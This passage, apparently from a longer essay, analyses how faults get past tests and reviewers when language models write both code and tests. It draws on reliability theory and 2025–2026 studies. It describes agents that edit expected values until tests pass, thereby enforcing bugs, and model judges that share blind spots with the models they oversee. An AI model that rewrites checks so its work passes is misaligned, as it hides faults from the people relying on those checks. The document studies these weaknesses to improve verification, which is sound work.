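Each method alone fails on 1% of inputs in every row. Littlewood and Miller show that two versions can, in theory, fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent, but Littlewood and colleagues see no way to justify assuming this for a real system. They also warn against choosing a method only because it is different, since pairing a version from each method could be worse than using two versions from the better method if the other method fails far more often.

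Ghanem applies Littlewood and Miller's formula to a builder and a verifier. Here *x* stands for a task, such as a requirement to implement. One function gives the chance that the builder makes a fault in that task, and the other gives the chance that the verifier misses a fault there. The share of tasks in which a fault gets through is the product of the two average rates plus the covariance between the two functions.

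Testing a verifier on planted faults can make a pass look more reliable than it is. Suppose that 20 of 100 tasks contain a tricky rule. The builder gets 12 of those wrong, along with 8 of the other 80, so its error rate *q* is again 0.2. The verifier misses half of all faults in the tricky tasks and none elsewhere. With one fault planted in each task, it would miss 10 out of 100, which suggests a miss rate *b* of 0.1. But the builder's own faults are concentrated in the tricky tasks, and the verifier misses 6 of the 20, so *b* is really 0.3. If the verifier also accepts all 80 correct results, it passes 86 in total, of which 6, or 7%, are wrong. Based on the planted faults, the team would have expected 2.4%.

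Ghanem proposes measuring independence by dividing a verifier's miss rate on the builder's own faults by its miss rate on faults from elsewhere. A ratio of 1 indicates independence, and the ratio of 3 in this example means that the verifier misses the builder's faults at three times the rate of other faults. The ratio applies only to a particular builder and verifier, since the same verifier may be nearly independent of one builder and far from independent of another. A person can also lose independence by reading the machine's verdict before forming an opinion. Ghanem expects the ratio to exceed 1 when the builder and verifier share a model, because a model tends not to flag the patterns it tends to write, but presents this as a hypothesis to test.

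### The same input and the same error

Two programs that fail on the same input may give the same wrong answer or different ones. Eckhardt and Lee count both cases as joint failures because they have flight control in mind, where an aircraft may have no safe fallback if its programs disagree. Knight and Leveson's total of 1,255 joint failures also includes both cases.

The difference matters a great deal for a test. Suppose the shop accepts coupons and deducts them from the order total before working out delivery. A customer buys goods for $60 and uses a $10 coupon, so the total is exactly $50 and delivery should be free. The shop's function still has the wrong threshold and charges $5. One tester misreads the threshold in the same way. Another understands the threshold but deducts the coupon twice and gets a total of $40.

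| Source of the answer | Delivery fee | Amount to pay |
|---|---|---|
| The requirement | $0 | $50 |
| The shop's code | $5 | $55 |
| The tester who misreads the threshold | $5 | $55 |
| The tester who deducts the coupon twice | $5 | $45 |

Both testers are wrong about an order that the code also gets wrong. If their tests compare the amount to pay, the one with the misread threshold passes and hides the fault. The one with the double deduction fails, because $45 isn't $55. Somebody then has to look at the order, and can discover both mistakes by working through the requirement. So a bad test can still expose bad code if its mistake is different from the code's.

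If the testers compare only the delivery fee, both tests pass. The fee can only be $0 or $5, so any two wrong answers must match. The same is true of the decision to launch an interceptor, or any other yes-or-no result. When tests compare a result with more possible values, such as the full amount or the whole receipt, different mistakes are more likely to show up as disagreements.

The joint failure rate in Eckhardt and Lee's formula is therefore an upper limit on how often a wrong expected value lets wrong code through. The actual rate may be far lower if the errors usually differ. Knight and Leveson describe a railway system in Gothenburg that relied on errors being different. It ran two signal-control programs and turned the signals red whenever their results differed. Trains stopped unnecessarily if only one program was wrong, but a dangerous signal required both to make the same error.

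A failed test is the same kind of safeguard only if whoever responds to it checks the requirement. An agent that copies the displayed amount into the test, as Playwright's healer can, would change the expected amount from $45 to $55, and the test would no longer flag the mismatch.

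## Tests that repeat the code's mistakes

An agent that changes an expected amount from $45 to $55 because the page shows $55 has copied the value from the program under test. This can happen even if the agent misread nothing, because it only has to assume that the program's output is correct. A fault can also get into a test when the code and the test share a misreading of the requirement, as with "$50 or more" in the free-delivery example. In that case, the agent would write the same test even if somebody had deleted the function first, because the mistake comes from how it read the requirement.

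Copying and misreading can both produce the line `assert delivery_fee(50) == 5`, but they need different precautions. Hiding the code from the model that writes the tests prevents copying but not a shared misreading, because the model can misread the requirement again. Several experiments from 2026 give some idea of how much harm copying does by comparing tests written with and without sight of the faulty code.

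### Four kinds of test

Researchers can classify a test by running it on two versions of a program, one with a fault and one without. Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, distinguish four classes this way. The shop's delivery function can illustrate all of them:

| Assertion | With the fault (`>`) | Corrected (`>=`) | Class |
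|---|---|---|---|
| `delivery_fee(50) == 0` | Fails | Passes | Fault-revealing |
| `delivery_fee(50) == 5` | Passes | Fails | Fault-enforcing |
| `delivery_fee(80) == 0` | Passes | Passes | Weak |
| `delivery_fee(50) == 4` | Fails | Fails | Invalid |

The test of an $80 order is weak only against this fault. It would still catch a later change that charged everyone for delivery. A team that has only the faulty version can't tell the weak test from the one that enforces the fault, because both pass.

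The invalid test uses the one order that exposes the fault, but its expected value matches neither version's output. *On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis, 2026) distinguishes between triggering a fault and detecting it. A test triggers a fault if the faulty and correct programs behave differently on its input. It detects the fault only if it also fails on the faulty program and passes on the correct one. Three of the four tests above trigger the delivery fault, and one detects it.

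### Tests written after the code

Konstantinou and colleagues studied whether a model tests a program less well after writing it. They took tasks from three collections of Python exercises (HumanEval+, MBPP and BigCodeBench), which supply descriptions, correct solutions and reference tests. Five models wrote ten solutions to each task: Claude Haiku 4.5, Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and two small OpenAI models, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5-mini. From the solutions that ran but gave wrong outputs, the researchers dropped any that failed more than half of the reference tests and picked the one for each task that failed the fewest, which left faults that were hard to expose.

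The models then wrote tests in two main ways. In the first, the conversation already contained the description and the faulty program, presented as the model's own answer, and the user then asked for unit tests. In the second, the model saw only the description, in a new session. The model could repair tests that didn't compile, but nobody asked it to change failing assertions.

Tests written after the faulty code detected about 14% of the faults, compared with about 25% for tests written in a fresh session from the description alone. All five models did better in the fresh session, by 8 to 18 percentage points, and each difference was statistically significant.

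Giving a fresh session the faulty code along with the description removed the advantage, lowering detection by an average of 13 percentage points. Taking away the description, which contained the correct rule, and leaving only the code lowered detection by another 2 points, which was not statistically significant. Once the models could see the code, they apparently took most of their expected values from it.

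Asking the model to reason more carefully didn't help. Konstantinou and colleagues tried three techniques while the model could still see the code: summarizing the code before testing it, reasoning about the expected behaviour first (chain-of-thought prompting), and questioning and correcting the finished tests (chain-of-verification). Tests from all three techniques detected 13 to 16 percentage points fewer faults than tests written from the description alone.

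Line coverage, the share of the program's lines that the tests execute, would not have revealed the problem. It was between 95% and 99% for both main workflows, and the difference between them was at most about 1.5 percentage points for each model. The number of tests doesn't explain the result either. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote more tests with chain-of-verification (7,789) than from the description alone (4,374), but detected fewer faults.

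Tests written from the description often triggered the fewest faults but detected the most. They less often used an input that could reveal a fault, but when they did, they were more likely to detect it, probably because their expected values were more often correct. The researchers didn't check those values directly.

On MBPP, the researchers repeated the experiment with deliberately vague or incomplete descriptions. Tests written from these alone still detected 11 to 14 percentage points more faults than tests written from the original description and the code together.

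### How little either pass proves

The two detection rates give values for *b*, the chance that a suite passes wrong code, in the earlier formula for what a pass is worth. If 20% of changes are wrong (*q* = 0.2) and the tests never reject right code (*a* = 1), then:

| Tests written | *b* | Calculation | Chance that a passing change is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the faulty code | 0.86 | 0.172 / (0.172 + 0.8) | About 18% |
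| From the description alone | 0.75 | 0.15 / (0.15 + 0.8) | About 16% |

Before running any tests, the team faced a 20% risk that a change was wrong. Separating the tests from the code nearly doubles the share of wrong changes they catch, but a pass is still weak evidence that a change is right, because 15 of every 20 wrong changes get through, down from about 17.

These figures apply to faults chosen because they are hard to expose. A builder's ordinary mistakes include many that almost any test would catch, so *b* would be lower in practice. Real suites also reject some correct code, so *a* is below 1, which makes a pass weaker evidence that the code is correct for the same *b*.

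Mohsin, Kim and colleagues (2026) found a much lower *b* for repairs to real projects. In *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably*, they had a model write tests for 270 reported problems in open-source software and ran the tests on a fixed set of right and wrong repairs from several sources. The tests accepted 30% of the wrong repairs. Even so, only 23.5% of the repairs they accepted were right, though that share also depends on the mix of repairs in the set.

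Those tests had another weakness besides shared misreadings. The median number of assertions in a test was zero, so many of them could fail only if the program crashed or the script signalled a problem in some other way. Mohsin and colleagues then trained the model, first on examples of good repair sessions and then by rewarding it for writing correct repairs and tests that rejected wrong ones. Afterwards the median was 11 assertions, and the tests accepted only 12.6% of the wrong repairs.

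### What remains when the code is hidden

In the experiment by Konstantinou and colleagues, tests that couldn't have copied the code's faults still failed to detect three quarters of them. Some of those tests must have left out the inputs that would reveal a fault, while others included such an input but expected the wrong output.

Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues (2026) separated these possibilities in *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs*. They collected 6,066 faulty programs from the same five models, again choosing faults that were hard to expose. Tests that a model wrote with the faulty code in view triggered 32% to 62% of the faults, depending on the collection of exercises, but detected only 3% to 8%. The inputs were often good enough to trigger the fault, but the expected values were usually wrong.

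The researchers then kept the inputs that triggered a fault, hid the code, and had a model write new assertions from the task description. The detection rate rose by about 6.6 percentage points on average and, in the best case, from 1% to 28.6%. Even with inputs that triggered the fault and no faulty code to copy, the model usually failed to write an assertion that caught it.

A shared misreading would produce this result, but so would other causes. Some of the faulty programs came from descriptions that the researchers had chosen for their defects, so the model that wrote the code may never have had the full requirement. It is also hard to work out the exact output of a complicated function by hand, even for someone who understands the task. And the improvement appeared in only one of the three kinds of test suite that Hamidi and colleagues selected, and their explanation for this isn't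 convincing. Hiding the code left most of the problem in place, but the experiment doesn't show how much of what remained was due to misreading.

### Fault-enforcing tests in real projects

The programs in these exercises are short, and nobody maintains them. Charoosaei and colleagues studied tests for three large, widely used Python libraries: SciPy for scientific computing, Qiskit for quantum computing and pandas for data analysis. They took 145 merged pull requests and made small deliberate changes to the code, such as replacing one comparison with another. The shop's `>` in place of `>=` is this kind of fault.

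Of the 60,780 faulty versions, the study kept those that the project's own tests missed but that a model could expose with a new test within eight attempts. Each represented a faulty pull request that would have been merged. Claude Haiku 4.5 then received the code from before the pull request, the faulty code from after it, and the diff between the two. It wrote a test for the changed lines and had up to six turns to revise it, without seeing the corrected code.

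| Class | SciPy | Qiskit | pandas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault-revealing | 2.6% | 2.4% | 4.8% |
| Fault-enforcing | 16.9% | 8.4% | 16.9% |
| Weak | 64.6% | 69.5% | 41.4% |
| Invalid | 15.9% | 19.7% | 37.0% |
| Number of tests | 3,483 | 3,355 | 9,578 |

There were 3.5 to 6.5 times as many fault-enforcing tests as fault-revealing ones. The shares varied widely between pull requests, but in 92 of the 145, at least one inserted fault led to a fault-enforcing test.

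Some of these tests require behaviour that should have looked suspicious. In one SciPy pull request, the inserted fault reversed a check for a missing optimizer, so a call with default settings raised an error. The model wrote a test that requires this error. Depending on the project, between 37% and 57% of the fault-enforcing tests require the program to raise an error.

Charoosaei and colleagues also followed 2,480 pairs of a fault and a fault-enforcing test through the projects' later pull requests, for a median of four to nine months. They inserted the same fault into each later version and ran the test with and without the fault. At the end, 83% to 91% of the tests still passed on the faulty code and failed on the correct code. Nearly all the others dropped out of the study because someone had rewritten the faulty lines, and only seven began to detect their fault.

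The projects' developers kept adding their own tests during this time. At least one of these tests eventually failed on the inserted fault in 36% of cases in SciPy, but in only 8% in pandas and 6% in Qiskit.

The faults also rarely interfered with each other as they accumulated. In simulated histories with up to 24 faults in the same program, the other faults stopped a test from accepting its corresponding fault in fewer than 0.4% of runs.

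The survival rate is high partly because tests of unchanged functions keep giving the same result, and partly because the simulation left out the possibility that a user reports the fault and somebody fixes it. The rate shows that ordinary development seldom accidentally removes a test that enforces a fault.

### Keeping only tests that pass

This imbalance comes partly from how tests are generated. Tools that write regression tests usually keep a test only if it passes on the present code, on the assumption that the code is correct. A fault-revealing test fails on faulty code, so these tools discard it. The tests they keep for a faulty program are therefore all either weak or fault-enforcing, however good the model is.

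In the shop example, the model might first write the correct assertion, `delivery_fee(50) == 0`. The test fails, and the tool returns the failure to the model. If the model changes the 0 to 5, the test passes and the tool keeps it. If the model keeps the 0, the tool discards the test. Either way, the tool doesn't save the only draft that could have revealed the fault.

Charoosaei and colleagues used the same goal but also kept the last version of any test that still failed after six turns. All their fault-revealing tests come from this group, so the 2.4% to 4.8% leaves out any that were changed until they passed. The first drafts may have revealed more faults. Among the tests that passed, which are the only ones an ordinary tool would keep, 11% were fault-enforcing in Qiskit, 21% in SciPy and 29% in pandas.

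The ratio of fault-enforcing to fault-revealing tests therefore depends on the procedure as well as the model. Playwright's healer and the agents that Lee studied also edit tests until the tests pass, so they work under similar pressure. The researchers suggest that tools should report a failing test as a possible fault in the code instead of repairing or discarding it. Developers would then have to examine many false alarms, because invalid tests were far more common than fault-revealing ones in all three projects.

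An experiment without this filter found a smaller imbalance. In *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code*, Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026) had 11 models, mostly from 2025, write tests for 318 methods with real faults from open-source Java projects, and counted every test, whether or not it passed. Each fault came with the developers' correction. On average, 3.84% of the tests were fault-enforcing and 2.98% were fault-revealing, a ratio of about 1.3. The study also provides a check from a separate research group, since Papadakis is an author of the other three studies of copying described so far.

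When the same models saw the corrected method, 0.46% of their tests were fault-enforcing and 8.51% were fault-revealing. So seeing the faulty code led the models to write more harmful tests and fewer useful ones. One of the methods compares two pieces of text and should ignore the type of object that holds them. The faulty version returns "false" when it compares "abc" in an ordinary string with "abc" in a `StringBuilder`, and a model wrote a test that requires that answer.

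### Why better models copied more faults

Zhao and colleagues also measured the effect of faulty code on the models' probabilities. A language model assigns a probability to each token, or piece of text, given everything before it. For a test *T* made of tokens *t*₁, *t*₂ and so on, and a version of the code *C*, they computed the average log probability per token:

*S*(*T*, *C*) = (1/|*T*|) Σ log P(*t*ᵢ | *C*, *t*₁, …, *t*ᵢ₋₁)

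Here |*T*| is the number of tokens, and a score closer to zero means that the model assigns the text a higher probability. When DeepSeek-V3 scored the tests, fault-enforcing tests averaged −1.21 after the faulty code and −1.31 after the corrected code. This difference of 0.1 means that each token was about 10% more probable, on average, after the faulty code. Fault-revealing tests scored higher after the corrected code. Only the code before the tests changed, so this is direct evidence of copying.

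Models that wrote more fault-revealing tests from correct code also wrote more fault-enforcing tests from faulty code, and the correlation between the two counts was 0.90. Some models write more tests of every kind, so it is fairer to compare the shares of each model's tests, which had a correlation of 0.72. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, did worse on faulty code. On average, 4.61% of their tests were fault-enforcing, compared with 2.94% for models that answer directly.

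Models that read code more accurately write more fault-revealing tests from the corrected method and more fault-enforcing tests from the faulty one, because the same procedure can produce both. The model works out what the code it was given does on an input that triggers the fault, then records the result as the expected output. The correlation between the two counts therefore doesn't show that better models write worse tests when they work from a requirement.

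The developers' requirements were often unavailable, so Zhao and colleagues tried having the model reconstruct them. It read the faulty method, wrote a description of what the method was meant to do, and then wrote tests from that description. In every version of the experiment, the model could also see the method's name and the class around it. The table shows how many of the 318 methods received at least one test of each kind, averaged over the models:

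| What the model saw of the method | Methods with a fault-enforcing test | Methods with a fault-revealing test |
|---|---|---|
| The faulty code | 62 | 45 |
| The faulty code and the model's description | 61 | 52 |
| The description alone | 48 | 73 |
| A description written after looking for mistakes | 42 | 87 |
| Neither code nor description | 29 | 55 |

Even without code or a description, the models revealed more faults than they did when given the code. A description helped much more when the code was not provided, which agrees with Konstantinou and colleagues' finding that models mostly ignore a description when they are also given the code.

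The model can still copy a fault into its description. In the shop, it might read the faulty function and write "delivery is free for orders over $50". Two people checked the 318 descriptions that Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote after it had looked for mistakes. Only 48 kept the original fault, but 24 of the 43 methods with a fault-enforcing test had one of those 48 descriptions.

*Understanding LLM-Driven Test Oracle Generation* (Bodicoat, Jahangirova and Terragni, 2026) seems to contradict all this. For each of 36 real Java faults, the researchers gave two older models the input that exposes the fault and asked them to write only the assertions. Showing the models the whole faulty class raised the share of successful tests from 41% to 54%.

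But the models could also see from the class which functions they could call, and the share of tests that compiled rose from 49% to 76%. Dividing the success rate by the compilation rate suggests that about 83% of the tests that compiled without the class were right, compared with 70% of those that compiled with it. The comparison is rough, because the tests that compiled without the class may have been the easier ones. Code can also contain a statement of its purpose. In one of the faulty classes, a comment described the operation as a "deep copy", meaning a fully separate copy, but the code below it made two objects share data.

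### Writing the tests first

Writing the tests first seems an obvious precaution, because a model can't copy from code that doesn't exist yet. In test-driven development, programmers write one small test, run it to see it fail, write just enough code to make it pass, tidy the code and then start on the next test. *TDD-Agent* (2026) describes an agent that submits a first set of tests before it writes any code. The paper argues that this forces the agent to decide what the requirement means.

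Writing tests before the code prevents the agent from copying the code's behavior into the first tests, but the tests and the code can still share a misreading of the requirements. An agent that wrongly thinks delivery is free only above $50 will write `delivery_fee(50) == 5` first and then a function that satisfies it. Writing the test first may even make the misreading harder to notice, because the agent then sees the wrong function pass.

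In the August 2026 experiment *TDD inside the agent loop*, Böckeler had Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents write several small programs, either with or without instructions to follow test-driven development. All the agents had a target of at least 80% coverage. Claude Opus 4.8 then ranked the solutions without knowing how the agents had worked.

Test-driven development brought no clear improvement. Across five comparisons, Opus ranked a test-driven solution first only once, and the other test-driven solution in that comparison came last. The test-driven suites were no better overall at catching small deliberate faults. The test-driven sessions used about 3 to 8.5 times as many tokens, but the difference in cost was probably smaller because the count includes text reread from a cache, which is cheaper.

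Some of the test-driven solutions also had circular tests, which ran the program's own code to obtain the "expected" answer. A circular test in the shop could look like this:

```python
def test_total_includes_delivery():
    assert amount_to_pay(50) == 50 + delivery_fee(50)
```

If the test and `amount_to_pay` both call `delivery_fee`, the test passes whether the fee is $0 or $5. Writing tests first doesn't prevent this, because an agent can write such a test before either function exists. The report program that added a headcount to a dollar total also came from a test-driven session, and it had a test that required the wrong sum.

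Seeing a test fail first doesn't solve the problem. If `delivery_fee` doesn't exist yet, both `delivery_fee(50) == 0` and `delivery_fee(50) == 5` fail. The survey *Test-Driven Approaches to Software Engineering with Large Language Models* therefore considers whether the failure concerned the missing behaviour, as well as whether the agent ran the test and saw it fail. Böckeler found that agents sometimes skipped this step or wrote so much code in advance that the next test passed immediately.

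The step is more useful when an earlier version of the program exists. Mohsin and colleagues had a program run each test with and without the agent's repair, and gave no credit to a test that passed both times. With this comparison and a wider search for possible repairs, the agent solved 52.8% of the problems. Without the comparison, it solved 47.4%. The comparison shows that the repair changed something the test measures, but the new behaviour can still be wrong.

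The trial covered three tasks, all new programs of modest size, and some comparisons reused the same solutions. Only six of the 18 sessions had no instruction to write tests first. A model ranked the code by quality, which is not the same as counting its faults. The trial gives no reason to expect a large benefit from test-driven development inside an agent's loop, but it's far too small to rule out a modest one.

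*From Runnable to Shippable* (2026), a larger experiment, did find a benefit. Agents built 20 web applications with the model MiniMax M3, and every test-driven arrangement produced more accurate applications than the same agent without one. These arrangements also sent test results back to the agent writing the code, so the improvement may have come from the feedback rather than from writing tests first. The feedback sometimes did harm, because wrong test results led agents to repair code that already worked and use up their allowance of feedback before reaching the real faults.

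Böckeler's result is compatible with the gap between 14% and 25% that Konstantinou and colleagues found. Their fresh session made a difference because the model couldn't see the program. They call this a "test-driven workflow", but the faulty programs already existed, and the tests never guided any coding. In Böckeler's sessions, the agent wrote a test, then some code, then another test, so from the second test onward its context contained its own code. Its context also contained any plan it had made for the rest of the program. Test-driven development within one session therefore leaves most of the opportunity for copying the code's mistakes into the tests.

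## Whether a fresh session or another model helps

A team can remove that opportunity by having a new session write the tests, provided it can't see the code. It can also give the tests to a different model. Each change removes something that the builder and the tester have in common, but not everything:

| Who writes the tests | What no longer connects the tester to the builder | What they still share |
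|---|---|---|
| The same model in a fresh context | The conversation, plan and code | The requirement, all of the training and usually the tools |
| Another model from the same company | Also the exact model | The requirement, probably much of the training data, and often the tools |
| A model from another company | Also the company's own training methods | The requirement, much public text and code, and sometimes the tools |

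All three testers work from the same requirement. Suppose the shop's requirement doesn't specify whether the $50 threshold applies before or after a coupon. No model can find the answer there, and if most shops in the training data deduct the coupon first, models from rival companies may all make the same guess. A second reader may well get "orders of $50 or more ship free" right, because that sentence is clear.

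A new session is independent of the builder only if it can't pick up the builder's interpretation. Sion and April point out that a second agent can inherit a misreading from the builder's code, reasoning or tests. In the experiment by Konstantinou and colleagues, a new session lost its advantage when it was shown the faulty code. An agent that starts in the project's folder will usually find the code unless someone has kept it out.

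### The Knight–Leveson experiment with agents

If models from different companies made unrelated mistakes, their programs would rarely fail together. Ron and colleagues tested this by giving agents the missile-interceptor specification that students had worked from in 1986. They ran 23 models across five agent programs, including Claude Code, Codex and Cursor, and asked each model for three versions, one each in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed 200 random tests.

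On a million further inputs, 27 of the 48 programs never failed. Two or more programs failed on the same input 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. This excess is smaller than the tenfold excess in 1986, but the ratios aren't comparable because one very faulty program accounts for most of the joint failures expected by chance.

One group of programs caused nearly all the joint failures. The published counts of matching pairs imply that 16 of the 21 programs with any failures failed on exactly the same inputs. The most common mistake was in two conditions that test whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many programs computed the circle through all three points, but a smaller circle can sometimes contain them. For example, the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1) fit in a circle of radius 5, while the circle through all three has a radius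 of 13. If the permitted radius is 6, the faulty programs wrongly report that the points don't fit.

The mistake appeared in all three languages and in programs from several agents. Among pairs of faulty programs from the same agent, 65% failed on identical inputs. Among pairs from different agents, which mostly ran models from different companies, the figure was still 55%.

Another fault came from the specification, which left open how to measure an angle. The two methods give the same result in exact arithmetic but can differ under the limited-precision comparison that the specification required. Ron and colleagues' reference program used one method, and some of the agents' programs used the other. Another model may choose either method, so changing the model doesn't remove this kind of problem.

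Majority voting still reduced failures. Ron and colleagues formed all 17,296 possible groups of three programs and took the majority answer on each input. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. The worst group failed on 419 inputs, compared with 10,469 for the worst program.

Much of this gain came from outvoting that one program, which produced more than half of all the failures. Without it, single programs would have averaged about 173 failures. Voting did little against the circle mistake, because any group with two of the 16 matching programs fails whenever those two do. None of the accepted programs from Codex failed, so a team that had chosen one of them would have gained nothing from a vote.

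### Voting among twelve models

A larger study found a similar pattern across many tasks, not just the interceptor problem. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models 224 programming-contest problems to solve in five languages, with three styles of prompt. They discarded programs that failed any of three basic tests, then compared the failures of the rest.

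The benefit of voting was measured as the actual gain in reliability divided by the gain that independent failures would have given. For example, single programs might solve 80% of problems, and a group with independent failures 90%. If the real group solves 84.3%, the result is 4.3 points divided by 10, or 0.43.

That figure was for groups of three, and groups of five did hardly better at 0.44. When all the programs in a group came from one model, the figure fell to 0.27 for three and 0.24 for five. Mixing models gave 0.44 for both sizes. Mixing programming languages helped less, and changing the prompt made little difference. This suggests that someone choosing a tester would gain more from using another model than from asking the same model to "be creative".

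Even the mixed groups gained less than half of what they would have if their programs had failed independently. The share of problems solved rose from 88% for single programs to 90% with three and 91% with five. No combination beat the best single model. The strongest pair, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-OSS, reached 97%, but GPT-OSS alone reached 98%.

Programs also shared more failures on edge cases, such as the largest permitted input. Shared failures exceeded chance by about 2.0 standard deviations on ordinary tests and 3.4 on edge cases. Part of that difference arises because this statistic grows with the number of tests, and each problem had about twice as many edge-case tests as ordinary ones. Still, edge cases, such as an order of exactly $50, are the inputs for which a team most needs an independent answer.

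Programs that failed in different ways sometimes made the same mistake. Nogueira and colleagues examined about 650 faulty programs by hand. On one problem about connected squares in a grid, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most of them considered only totals, such as the size of the grid, and ignored how the squares were arranged.

Most of the models were small or from 2025. Contest problems also have unusually precise descriptions, while real requirements are vaguer, which leaves more room for different programs to be based on the same misreading.

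### From two programs to a program and its tests

These experiments are only indirect evidence about tests, because a program has to handle every input, while a tester chooses a few and works out the answers. Results about pairs of programs are relevant to whether the tester's expected value will be right where the code is wrong, but not to whether the tester will think of testing that input.

A tester may also have an easier job than a second programmer. The tester can see that (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1) fit in a circle of radius 6 without knowing a general method for finding the smallest circle. Drawing the three points is enough to find the right answer and expose the fault. But a model that assumes the circle must pass through all three points will probably write the wrong expected value as well.

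If two of three programs are wrong in the same way, a vote gives the wrong answer, but a single correct test would still fail and alert someone, even if every other tester had made the builder's mistake. The voting results therefore understate how useful a second opinion can be when somebody investigates disagreements.

Suppose the builder's program is one of the 16 that failed on identical inputs in Ron and colleagues' experiment. Fifteen of the other 47 programs fail on the same inputs. A checker picked at random from those 47 would probably repeat the wrong answer about a third of the time and expose the fault in most other cases. If we assumed the programs failed independently, the check would look almost perfect, since most of the 47 fail on fewer than one input in a thousand.

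### When two models are both wrong

Multiple-choice questions give a cleaner measure of shared mistakes, because researchers can see which wrong answer each model chose. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, analysed two public collections of results. In one, Helm, 71 models each answered about 14,000 questions with four options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. In the other, with 349 models and usually ten options, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

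Even two strangers would agree more often than random choice predicts on a question with one tempting wrong answer, so the results don't show that one model copied another. But a tester that makes the same mistake as the builder is just as unhelpful whatever the reason.

After Kim and colleagues allowed for factors such as accuracy, being from the same company raised the agreement rate by only 2 percentage points on Helm and 7 in the other collection. Those increases are small compared with the 27 to 30 points by which the average pair exceeded chance. More accurate models agreed more, even when they came from different companies. Models with different brand names can also differ very little. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues knew of no published connection between them.

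Two accurate models agree often simply because both are usually right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, therefore subtract the agreement expected from the models' accuracy:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose two models each answer 80% of five-option questions correctly. If their errors were independent, both would be right on 64% of questions and both wrong on 4%. They would pick the same wrong option in a quarter of the cases where both are wrong, so the expected agreement is 65%. If they actually agree on 79%, κ is (0.79 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65), or 0.4. A κ of 0 means that the models agree no more often than independent models of the same accuracy would. The published measure also uses the probability that each model assigns to every option.

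Across 130 models, κ between models from different developers rose with their accuracy. Goel and colleagues also had nine models judge other models' written answers, and each judge gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled its own. The more similar models were often also more accurate, which explains part of the effect, but it remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

So as models improve, they make fewer mistakes, but a larger share of those mistakes may be ones that other models also make. Both studies compared models that answered the same question separately, and neither had one model check another's code. All of the models date from 2025 or earlier.

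### Whether to prefer accuracy or difference

A tester from another company may make different mistakes but more of them. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, separate the two effects. Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the rates at which two models accept false claims, and let ρ be the correlation between those errors. The rate at which both accept the same false claim is:

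P(both accept) = *p*₁*p*₂ + ρ √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

As in Littlewood and Miller's formula, the first term is the rate under independence and the second is the covariance. Suppose the first model accepts 20% of false claims:

| Second model | Its error rate | ρ | Both accept a false claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same family | 20% | 0.36 | 9.8% |
| Another family, equally accurate | 20% | 0.26 | 8.2% |
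| Same family, more accurate | 10% | 0.36 | 6.3% |
| Another family, less accurate | 30% | 0.26 | 10.8% |

A family is a group of related models, usually from one company. The correlations in the table are averages that Gorbett and colleagues measured, but the error rates are made up. In this example, halving the second model's error rate helps more than switching families, and a less accurate model from another family is worse than a more accurate one from the same family.

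In one experiment, 15 downloadable models judged a fixed set of true and false claims. The researchers trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate at which both models accepted a false claim fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With the other type, that rate rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. The rate ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so a team learns much more by measuring a particular pair than by checking who made the models.

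The same limits apply to larger panels. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) estimates how many independent judges would be worth as much as *n* correlated ones:

effective votes = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

Nine models with an average error correlation of 0.39 count as about 2.2 independent votes. The best single judge roughly matched or beat the panel on all three datasets. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used 21 combinations of models and prompts to check product labels, measured correlations of 0.53 within a family and 0.34 across families. At those values, three judges count as about 1.5 independent votes if they come from the same family and 1.8 if they come from different families.

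### Models that check finished answers

Some experiments came closer to verification by having one model judge another's completed answer. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) studied 37 models on nine sets of problems, including mathematics, logic puzzles and factual questions. They defined a verifier's gain as the share of accepted answers that are right minus the share of all answers that are right. If 60% of a model's answers are right, and 75% of the answers the verifier accepts are right, the gain is 15 percentage points.

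Gains were largest when the verifier came from another model family, and smallest when a model checked its own answers. Models that were better at solving problems were also more likely to accept their own wrong answers. One possible reason is that some of these models already check themselves while solving a problem, which leaves less for a second check to find. Lu and colleagues count two generations of one company's models as separate families, so the results suggest that a sufficiently different model from the same company may help, but aren't strictly evidence for using another company's model.

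A more controlled experiment found no such benefit. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) had models propose findings on 300 factual claims and support each finding with quotations. An auditor model then judged the quotations without being told which side they were meant to support. All the models worked from the same prepared evidence. Using an auditor from a different model family did not make the approved verdicts correct more often or more independent of a separate judge's verdicts.

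Lu and colleagues' verifiers saw the answer before judging it, and Pavlíček and colleagues' auditor was given the quotations. A tester who works only from the requirement has to produce an answer from scratch, so these results don't show which model should write the tests.

### A fresh session and a rival model as testers

Sion and April tested two of the three changes of author, a new session and a different model, on actual test-writing. They used three small services, which managed documents and payments, room bookings, and equipment loans. For each service, Claude Sonnet 5.5 received the specification and a few basic tests, then wrote the program and its own tests. A new session of the same model wrote more tests, first from the specification alone and then with access to the program. In a separate condition, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 wrote these additional tests in the same way.

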